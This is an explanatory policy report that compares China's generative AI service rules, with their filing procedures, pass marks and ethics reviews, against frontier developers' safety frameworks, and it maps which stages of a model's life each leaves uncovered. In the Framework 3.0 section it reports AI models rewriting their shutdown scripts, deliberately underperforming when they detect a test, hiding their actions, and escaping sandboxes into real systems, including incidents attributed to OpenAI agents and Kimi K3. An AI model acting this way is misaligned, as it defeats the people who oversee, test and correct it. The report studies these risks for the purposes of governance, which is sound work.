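# What China's AI service rules and frontier developers' safety frameworks each leave uncovered

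## What are the two approaches, and what is a scope gap?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. China regulates it mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, administrative rules in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. In the United States and Europe, several developers of the most capable models wrote their own safety frameworks, which are company policies for testing models for dangerous abilities and matching safeguards to the results. The first appeared in September 2023.

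The two approaches are awkward to compare because the Chinese rules start from a service and its users, while the frameworks start from a model and what it can do. Each leaves some situations uncovered. A rule's scope is the range of situations it covers, and a scope gap is a situation that no binding duty in a given set of rules covers.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's servers, so the customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Because capability is hard to measure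 and the frontier keeps moving, legislators often use training compute as a proxy for capability.

### China's rules for services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies. It began as an agency for managing internet content. According to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, it became the dominant technology regulator between 2020 and 2022, when it began regulating the algorithms that choose what people see on Chinese platforms. Its 2022 rules on those algorithms created a mandatory register, which the CAC later adapted for generative AI.

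The agency's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, was much stricter than the final text. It would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the agency adopted many of the suggestions in the final text of July 2023. The concerns behind the rules were still largely about information. The Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, an official Q&A on the measures, lists the harms as false information, infringement of personal data rights, threats to data security, and bias.

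Under the measures, providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, is an example. On 15 July 2026 the CAC named it among seven newly filed services that run on phones, according to the Chinese news site iFeng in *7款手机端侧大模型备案通过，苹果智能在列* (2026). In October the industry ministry's licence record for a new iPhone showed a filing number for the language model on the device, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Mainland customers were still waiting for the features. The product had launched nearly two years before, according to Tate (2026) in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026)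 dated the first consumer release, on iPhones, to December.

Apple had built and shipped the software long before the filing, which it needed because it wanted to offer the features to the public in mainland China. The July entry covered phones, and tablets and laptops followed only in November. Under a rule that applies to a service, the regulator looks at a product in the form people will use.

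Providers had completed 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 products had been registered. Registration is a separate step, handled by the agency's local offices, for products that call an already filed model, for instance through an API. September and October alone added 133 filings and 224 registrations, so most of the new products were built on another provider's filed model.

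English-language writing often calls the procedure licensing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists it under "Authorisation, registration and licensing", and a China Daily headline described Apple's product as "approved". The Chinese word is *bei'an*, roughly "putting on record". Whether the procedure works as a licence in practice depends on what the CAC can refuse and what a company may do before it has a filing number.

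### Developers' frameworks for their own models

The idea of a frontier safety framework came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. "Western" is a loose label for this group, which includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no company from mainland China.

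OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR excerpted, is a good example because its triggers are explicit. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of risk it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. OpenAI then commits not to deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and to keep it suitably secure during development. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development itself, even if it has no plans to release the model.

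A developer's safety framework can apply without a regulator's involvement, and even if no member of the public uses the model. But the company writes the framework and can change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the policy as the company's "voluntary framework", and its changelog lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from about the first seven months of 2026. Any claim about a framework's scope therefore needs a date. It also needs to be checked against the law, because California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

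### Four questions about scope

Four things determine the scope of any rule, whether a ministry or a company wrote it: whom it binds, what it covers (a service, a model or a developer), which event triggers it, and where it applies. The Chinese measures differ from OpenAI's two thresholds on all four.

| Question | China's Interim Measures | OpenAI's framework, as excerpted by METR |
|---|---|---|
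| Whom does it bind? | Any organisation or individual that provides a generative AI service, including through an API | OpenAI |
| What does it attach to? | The service | The model and its capabilities |
| Which event triggers it? | Offering the service to the public | The model reaching a High or Critical threshold |
| Where does it apply? | Wherever the service comes from, if it serves the public in mainland China | No territorial limit in the thresholds |

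The questions are worth asking separately because a rule can be broad on one and narrow on another. The Chinese measures bind a very wide range of parties, including individuals, but only after one particular event. OpenAI's framework applies early but binds only OpenAI, so a rival with an equally dangerous model has no obligations under it, even if the rival has no framework of its own.

The trigger for a duty is also easy to confuse with the activity the duty regulates. China's rule that training data must come from lawful sources concerns training, but it applies to "providers". *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a provider as somebody who uses generative AI technology to provide a generative AI service. A laboratory that trains a model but never offers a service therefore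 does not have this duty, though China's general laws on data and personal information still apply to it.

### Five stages in the life of a model

Because a rule's scope depends on its triggers, the same model can move in and out of scope without any change to its weights. Five stages show where this happens.

1. Research and training runs from the first experiments to a finished model that only the people developing and testing it can use.
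2. Internal deployment begins when the developer puts the model to work inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, without offering it to outsiders.
3. Open-weight release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.
4. Public service at home is an app, website or API that the developer opens to the public in its own country. For a Chinese developer, that is mainland China.
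5. Use abroad covers everything beyond that border: the developer's own foreign service, foreign customers who call its API, and foreign companies that run downloaded weights themselves.

A model can go through these stages in any order and can be in several at once. A developer might publish weights on the same day it opens a chatbot at home, while its engineers keep using a stronger version internally. The last two stages also depend on whether one takes the developer's or the regulator's perspective. When Apple brings its features to Shanghai, Apple is deploying them abroad, but the CAC regards them as an ordinary domestic service.

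Internal deployment carries different risks from research, even though the model stays inside the company in both cases, because a model at work has access to real systems instead of just answering test questions. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. The company expects this threshold to matter first for models used extensively within major AI companies, where they could influence how their own successors are trained and how staff judge their safety. A rule that applies only from public launch would take effect too late to address that risk.

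Open-weight release raises a different difficulty. The provider of a service can correct the model, restrict a user or shut the service down, and the Chinese measures rely on those powers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people download. Someone else may then build a service on one of those copies, which can change whom a rule binds even though the model is the same.

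### No rule, an unclear rule, or only guidance

The four questions do not always have a clear yes-or-no answer at each stage. People who call something "unregulated" may mean any of three things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

A scope gap exists where a particular set of rules does not apply at all. The Chinese measures, for example, expressly exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public. An institute in Beijing that trains a model and keeps it in its own laboratory is therefore outside the measures, and interpreting them differently cannot change that. Only a new rule, or a different existing one, could cover the institute. Another law may well do so already, which is why a scope gap is always a gap in a particular set of rules.

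Sometimes the text leaves it unclear whether a rule applies. The measures apply to services offered "to the public", and they define generative AI technology, providers and users, but not the public. Suppose a company sells access only to a few hundred hospitals under contract. From the wording alone, a lawyer could argue that hospital staff are members of the public, or that a closed group of business customers is not. It would be wrong to report either that there is a gap or that the rule applies. A regulator's explanation or a settled practice could resolve the question without a new law.

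Guidance may shape what people do, but nobody has to follow it, so there is still a scope gap where only guidance applies. Even a binding document can contain guidance. The Chinese measures encourage the use of safe and reliable chips and software, but a provider who uses others breaks no duty. Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. For AI that could automate most AI research, Anthropic expects the recommendations to involve internal controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its usage policy. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", although it has made some commitments that depend on its competitors doing the same.

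The word "binding" fits company frameworks only loosely. A developer's firm commitment is stronger than guidance, but it is still a public promise, and unless a law or contract backs it, outsiders can do little more than criticize the company for breaking it. Whether a company's commitments cover a situation is therefore a separate question from whether any law requires the company to keep them. Even the first question takes some care, because not every stated goal is a firm commitment. For example, Anthropic describes the goals in the safety roadmaps its policy requires as public targets rather than hard commitments.

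A rule can also apply to a model without requiring the right thing. A chatbot on the Chinese market can have a valid filing, and a provider responsible for its content, without anyone having measured whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. A Western model can clear every threshold in its developer's framework and still spread falsehoods of the kind that worry the CAC. The two sets of rules were written with different harms in mind.

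## Which services do the Chinese rules cover?

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the mainland public, but on paper only some of those services have to file.

### What the articles say

Article 2 limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a chatbot open only to users in Hong Kong. It also exempts research and internal use. According to the translation on AGORA, news and publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation follow their own rules where the state has made any.

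Every provider the rules cover has general duties, whether or not it has to file. It is legally responsible, as the producer of online content, for what its service generates. It must label synthetic images and video, and run a complaints channel. When it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require it to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Penalties mostly come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can also suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

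Article 17 adds the security assessment and the filing, but only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

Under Article 20, if a service from outside the mainland breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other bodies, which take "technical measures" against it. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers from the Chinese firm Han Kun, read this as a power to block websites and apps. A foreign developer with no presence in China therefore risks losing access to the market. The lawyers add that a mainland company that builds a foreign model into its own product for the public must itself comply with the rules, and that regulators can penalise it if it does not.

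### How the July text became narrower

The April 2023 draft applied to anyone who would "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the mainland public, as quoted in PwC China's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Han Kun's comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the final version dropped "develop". The final version also dropped code from the list of outputs, but the list now ends with "other content", which is broad enough to include code.

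This change is smaller than it may seem, because the draft tied both verbs to serving the public and so never clearly covered a laboratory that had no plans for a public service. The draft did include development in its scope, so a company building a chatbot for the public could have had duties before launching it. The July text instead regulates the service itself, and its new exemption explicitly excludes anyone who does not offer one to the public.

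The regulators narrowed the assessment duty as well. The draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public, according to *China*, a July 2023 legal bulletin from the Library of Congress. The final text limits the duty to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulators also dropped a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a requirement that users register under their real names, and a three-month deadline for retraining a model so that it would not repeat illegal output.

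Duan and colleagues attribute the exemption for research and internal use, a change from the draft, to public comments. They say it greatly lightens the burden while a model is in development and helps companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their own staff more efficient. They see the change as part of a policy of encouraging innovation. The official Q&A that the Fushun government reposted is consistent with that view, since it describes the supervision of these services as tolerant and prudent, but it gives no reason for the exemption. The timing also fits, because Beijing was winding down a long crackdown on technology companies and wanted their help with a slow economic recovery. The motive is plausible, but the evidence for it comes more from the lawyers' reading and the context than from any official explanation.

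### Who counts as the public?

Which services the rules cover depends heavily on the undefined term "the public". A week after the measures took effect, two other Han Kun lawyers, Xie and Zhao (2023), published an interpretation in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, based on the rules and the little practice that existed. Their views are practitioners' predictions and do not bind regulators, but they help with the cases that companies ask about most.

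Employee tools are the easiest case to classify. Article 2 exempts a company that gives its own staff a chatbot for drafting or coding, because the company is using the technology without offering it to the public. This exemption applies to the employer, and the chatbot's supplier has to determine separately whether it is exempt too.

It is harder to tell whether the rules cover a supplier that sells an API to businesses. Article 22 counts a company that provides its service through an API as a provider, but only if the service reaches the public. Xie and Zhao argue that this depends on what the business customers do with the product. If a customer uses the model in a customer-service assistant that anyone can use, regulators are fairly likely to treat the product as a public service. The customer may be a provider too, because building a product on somebody else's model can be enough. If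 a bank's analysts use the same API to summarise reports, the case for exemption is much stronger.

Even then, the supplier has to check the rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for media that AI generates or alters. If a service could influence opinion, both its provider and any company that gives the provider technical support must make an algorithm filing under those rules. A supplier cannot assume that its customer's filing is enough. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) still listed both filing requirements in April 2026.

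An invitation-only trial is not automatically exempt either. Xie and Zhao warn that regulators may consider a service public once it has a certain number of testers, but they do not give the number. A trial with twenty invited researchers looks reasonably safe, but a developer that admits 200,000 people from a waiting list would be unwise to rely on the trial being invitation-only.

A university chatbot raises the same problem because its users are a large but closed group. On Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a registration form for AI projects on campus, project leaders state whether their users are the developers alone, one department, the whole campus or outsiders, and whether they expect more than 1,000 users. They also give the underlying model's filing number, if it has one. This is the university's own register, however, and nothing on the form indicates that a campus-only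 tool has to be filed with the CAC. A chatbot that requires a university login is probably exempt, while one that anybody can open on the web is public under any interpretation of the rules.

### Which public services have to file?

The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation comes from older internet rules, and neither the algorithm rules nor the generative AI rules define it. Xie and Zhao turn to a 2018 regulation on security assessments, which lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). The list ends with any other service that gives the public a channel for its views or could mobilise people for a particular activity.

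In the lawyers' experience, the authorities read the phrase broadly, so it may cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, even though such a chatbot does not obviously belong on that list. A service may qualify if its audience is fairly open and its users are unspecified, or if it has functions for commenting, messaging or posting. An open audience of unspecified users is also roughly what makes a service "public", so a chatbot that anyone can sign up for will usually meet both of the law's tests.

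### How does filing work?

Two procedures share the name *bei'an*. Algorithm filing, from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, is an online submission in which a company describes itself, its algorithm and the results of a self-assessment. When people in the industry speak of filing a large model, they usually mean a heavier procedure, which the Guangzhou government explains in an undated guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

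1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and collects the filing form.
2. It assesses its own service and prepares the documents, which include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It submits these with test accounts. Some accounts run with the company's added content filters and some without, so officials can see what the model produces on its own.
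4. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical review. A service that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to go through the filing again.

Hardly any of this is in the measures, which refer providers to "relevant state provisions" and the algorithm rules. The procedure takes months. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city then had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in the country.

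Registration, which applies to apps built on an already filed model, is less demanding than filing. Guangzhou's guide exempts these apps from submitting a security assessment report, the most demanding document in the package. The guide otherwise describes the same route for filing and registration, ending with the Cyberspace Administration of China, although that agency leaves registration to its local offices. Successful registrants receive a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

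The lighter route makes sense if the main concern is the underlying model's output, because officials have already tested that. It makes less sense when the app itself creates the risk, for instance by giving the model access to a user's bank account.

Filings have grown so quickly that older counts are misleading. One published count from April 2025 lists 346 filed services. By the end of that year there were 748, plus 435 registered products, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of August 2026, two months before the latest official count, there were 1,112 filings and 731 registrations, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

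The pace of filings and registrations has also increased. Digital Policy Alert recorded 48 new filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026. September and October had nearly three times as many filings and almost five times as many registrations. The official totals count every service that completed the procedure, so they do not show how many are still running or how many applicants failed or gave up.

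### What does the security assessment test?

The current national standard is GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so applicants have good reason to follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

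The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. Another twelve cover commercial violations and violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information. Providers build banks of test questions around these risks, and assessors check samples against fixed pass marks.

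| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of media | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each type of media | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
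| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing by having its model refuse anything political. The questions a general-purpose model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, which explains why officials ask for test accounts without the added filters.

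The standard also requires providers to check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), monitor inputs for attacks and reassess the model after important updates. If the model runs on a phone or other device, as some of Apple's do, the device needs a module that screens output with keyword lists and keeps safety logs. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

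None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability of the kind OpenAI's thresholds describe. The standard has no test of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or copy itself to another computer. An assessor could mark instructions for making a pathogen as unacceptable under the listed risks of endangering national security or somebody's health. But the assessment counts unacceptable answers and does not measure how much a model could help a capable and determined user. The pass mark also averages over all the risks. If twenty of the 1,000 sampled questions were about weapons, a model could answer all twenty in full and still pass that part of the assessment, provided it did well on the rest.

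An earlier document did mention these dangers. In February 2024, the committee that later administered the national standard issued technical requirements for the same assessment, which CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) translates. The committee told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The warning had no test or pass mark, and the 2025 standard omits it. The omission therefore changed little in practice, although it removed the only passage to which a test could have been attached. Officials may still ask about weapons when they test a model themselves. Guangzhou's guide mentions safety tests at the provincial stage but does not describe their content.

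The 2024 document also required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to use a filed model. The new standard omits this clause too, but the registration route still depends on using a filed model.

### Is filing a licence?

Under the text of the rules, the filing is not a permit. Article 17 requires filing, while Article 23 deals with permits separately and requires one only where another law does. In 2023 no law required a permit specifically for generative AI, according to Duan and colleagues, although a provider might need a licence for a related business such as telecoms or online video. The timetable also supports this reading. Under the algorithm rules that Article 17 refers to, a provider has ten working days after its service starts to submit the filing, and the regulator has thirty working days to process it. The April draft required the assessment before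 launch, but the final text dropped that wording.

In practice, a company that wants to run an open chatbot needs the number before launching it. Guangzhou's guide calls the procedure a filing for going online, and the company gets the number only after two levels of government have reviewed the service. Xie and Zhao found in 2023 that even algorithm filing, a simpler procedure, usually took two to three months because officials kept asking for corrections. The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China requires products already on the market to prominently display the name of the model they use and its number, so a missing number is easy to spot.

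Private companies help to enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China. In a notice quoted by Xie and Zhao, the store told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate there and referred them to the deep-synthesis rules. The two lawyers also expected customers in finance, telecoms and healthcare to start demanding proof of filing from their suppliers.

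The CAC also takes action itself. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). That total does not separate missing filings from other violations, so it is evidence of active enforcement in general but gives little indication of how often the CAC removes a service for lack of a number.

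For a chatbot aimed at the general public, then, filing works much like a licence to launch, and "approved" fairly describes Apple's position even if it is not the legal term. A public service that could not plausibly sway opinion may not need to file. The measures do not state the grounds on which the CAC may withhold a filing number, though one would expect licensing rules to do so. A company whose service fails can adjust the model and try again. If it thinks the decision was wrong, the most specific criteria it can cite are the pass marks in a recommended standard.

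## What governs Chinese models in research or internal use?

A Chinese company can train a powerful model and have its own engineers use it without filing anything with the CAC, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes research and internal use. Other rules might apply to a laboratory, but only the ethics review measures of April 2026 clearly impose duties on one.

| Instrument | Does it bind developers? | Whom does it address? | From which stage? |
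|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics review measures (trial), April 2026 | Yes | Universities, institutes, companies and others that do AI research and development | Research |
| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | No | The state | None for developers |
| Joint guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Unclear | Developers of agents | Probably development and use |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No | Developers, service providers and users | Research |
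| Comprehensive AI law | Not yet in existence | Undecided | Undecided |

China's general laws on data, personal information and network security also apply in a laboratory. They cover how a company handles data and runs its networks, but hardly address what its models can do.

### Ethics review

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments adopted the ethics measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published them on 3 April. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* describes their scope as research and technology development that may put human rights, public safety, health or the environment at risk. The measures can therefore apply to a developer that has no plans for a public launch. The full title includes the phrase "ethics review and services", where "services" means things like training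 and advice on ethics reviews, not AI products.

English-language accounts differ on whether the measures are binding. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline", while Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) calls them guidelines in the headline but regulations in the text. The Chinese title supports "regulations" because it uses *banfa* ("measures"), the same word as in the generative AI rules. "Trial" means that the ministries expect to revise the text, much as "interim" does. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, also describes the draft as a regulation that requires companies and universities to set up ethics committees or outsource the work. Research institutes seem to take the final text seriously. The Institute of Physics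 of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reprinted it in a 2026 staff newsletter on integrity, after several notices about disciplinary cases.

Most reviewing happens inside the organisation doing the research. Universities, companies and other bodies are responsible for managing their own reviews and should set up committees, according to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*. They can also commission a review from a local service centre, but that centre may not then re-examine the same project. Reviewers consider whether a project is fair, controllable and good for human well-being, and look at details such as how the developer chose its training data.

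Some projects also need a review by outside experts. China Electronics News, a trade paper, lists three kinds of research and development that do:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, apps and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

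For these projects, the developer's own committee or a service centre does a first review, and the developer then applies for an expert review. Companies owned by the central government apply to the ministry responsible for them, while most others apply to their local authorities. A panel of experts checks whether the first review followed the rules and reached reasonable conclusions, and the authorities reply within 30 days. The committee or centre then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion. It must follow up on the project, generally at least every six months, and start the process again if the ethical risks change substantially.

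A developer can skip the expert review if the project already has regulatory approval in the relevant area, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). Whether a CAC filing number counts as approval is debatable, since filing is not formally a permit. An internal model has no filing number, so its developer is less likely to benefit from this exemption.

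### Would a powerful model need expert review?

A general-purpose language model best fits the second item on the list. The item's wording closely resembles the test for which public services must file, but it describes what a model can do and applies to the model's development. On a broad reading, a laboratory that trains a strong chatbot model needs an expert review even if nobody outside the laboratory will ever use it. A narrower reading would cover only systems built to influence opinion. The authorities have read the similar phrase in the filing rules broadly, so the broad reading is safer for a developer to plan around.

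An internal coding agent is harder to classify. It may be highly autonomous, but writing software is not obviously a setting where health or safety is at risk, unless the software controls something like a power station.

None of the three items mentions weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. At least two have close counterparts in the general research ethics rules of 2023. CSET's translation of those rules, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, lists opinion-shaping models and highly autonomous systems alongside genetic engineering of human germ cells and invasive brain-computer interfaces. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would not need an expert review for that reason alone. The company's own committee should consider the danger as a matter of public safety, but it would be judging its employer's project with no capability threshold to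 apply.

The measures also suit research better than internal deployment. All three items on the list concern research and development. Follow-up reviews continue for as long as a listed project does. But when a company gives its staff a finished model, it is unclear whether that counts as a new activity that needs its own review.

MIIT piloted the ethics review system from 1 June to 30 November 2026, with each participating province nominating one or two cities, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The ministry monitored progress monthly and tracked ethics reviews and expert assessments, which gave it at least some view of research before release. But the stated concerns were mostly about finished products. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks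 that made the pilot necessary.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article put AI into one of the country's main technology laws for the first time, but it did not give developers new duties.

Under the article, the state will support research into AI theory and algorithms, promote training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, treats the article as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. A laboratory cannot breach the article until ministries write more detailed rules, and its practical value is probably that ministries can cite it when they do.

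### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, for instance by running programs or operating websites. Developers often use agents internally before selling them, so rules on agents could matter a great deal for internal use.

The CAC and other authorities jointly issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control", data poisoning and manipulated algorithms as security risks, and advise that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

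"Guidelines" and "require" suggest different kinds of document. Chinese ministries use guidelines mostly to explain what they want. When they want duties they can enforce, they usually issue measures or provisions that set penalties or point to a law that does. Reuters mentions no penalty, filing procedure or deadline, and a duty to "improve" an ability is hard to enforce because no particular level would satisfy it. It makes sense to treat the guidelines as a statement of what the regulators expect. A company that needs the regulators' goodwill would be unwise to ignore them, but it is unclear whether an inspector could punish a company for doing so.

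It is also unclear whether the guidelines cover agents that a developer uses only internally, since the Reuters account does not address internal use separately. An engineer who gives tasks to an agent is a user in the ordinary sense, so the advice about final decisions would make just as much sense there, but that does not mean developers have a duty to follow it.

### What is in Framework 3.0?

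The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes closest to addressing the dangers of powerful models in the laboratory. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released it on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Research institutes and companies helped write it. TC260 also issued the 2024 requirements for security assessments.

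Each version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has treated loss of control as less hypothetical than the one before. According to Reuters, the 2024 version could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress, with models that optimise and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of development will exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

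The new version also lists ways a model may go beyond its instructions while pursuing a goal. The model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse orders. TC260 gives three examples from industry reports. Some models disabled or rewrote the script that was meant to shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Models have also broken out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

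TC260 does not name the models, but the last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. A model can evidently cause this kind of trouble during testing, whether or not the public has access to it.

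Section 5.1 of the framework's guidelines covers the research and development of models and algorithms, so TC260's advice applies even if a model isn't offered to the public. The other three parts cover building and deploying applications, operating them, and using them. The 2025 version already had advice for researchers, such as being able to return to an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

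CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's national broadcaster, says that under the new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, companies should build safety into a product at every step, from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, told CNR that companies' self-assessments should be combined with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

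TC260 grades risks by where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. An internal frontier model would probably rank low for breadth of use and very high for intelligence. A grading that gives enough weight to intelligence could justify strict precautions for a model that only a few hundred people use. The Chinese rules on public services, by contrast, focus mainly on a system's audience.

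### What follows from its being guidance?

The framework is not legally binding, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products and related business, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

Chinese guidance often gains force this way, and TC260's 2024 requirements are an example. Jia Kai, a scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, pointed out that they were not mandatory and that their effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used them. He also called them an important reference for officials judging a service's safety. The recommended national standard has since taken over that role.

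This works because officials can compare a company's service with the guidance before they issue the filing number it wants. A company with a purely internal model never has to apply, so officials have no similar opportunity to check whether it followed section 5.1. They could make the spot checks that Li mentions, but they would first have to know that the model exists.

The standards that matter for filing also leave out some guidance, including the 2024 warning about self-replication and deception. MIIT's newer project does not seem to restore it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies in July to help build a safety benchmark for models. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, and its main dimensions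 include content safety, fairness and privacy.

Framework 3.0 came out two months after that notice, so the benchmark's designers could still take the framework into account. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the national broadcaster that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails. Such tests would be useful in a laboratory, but someone would still have to require the laboratory to run them.

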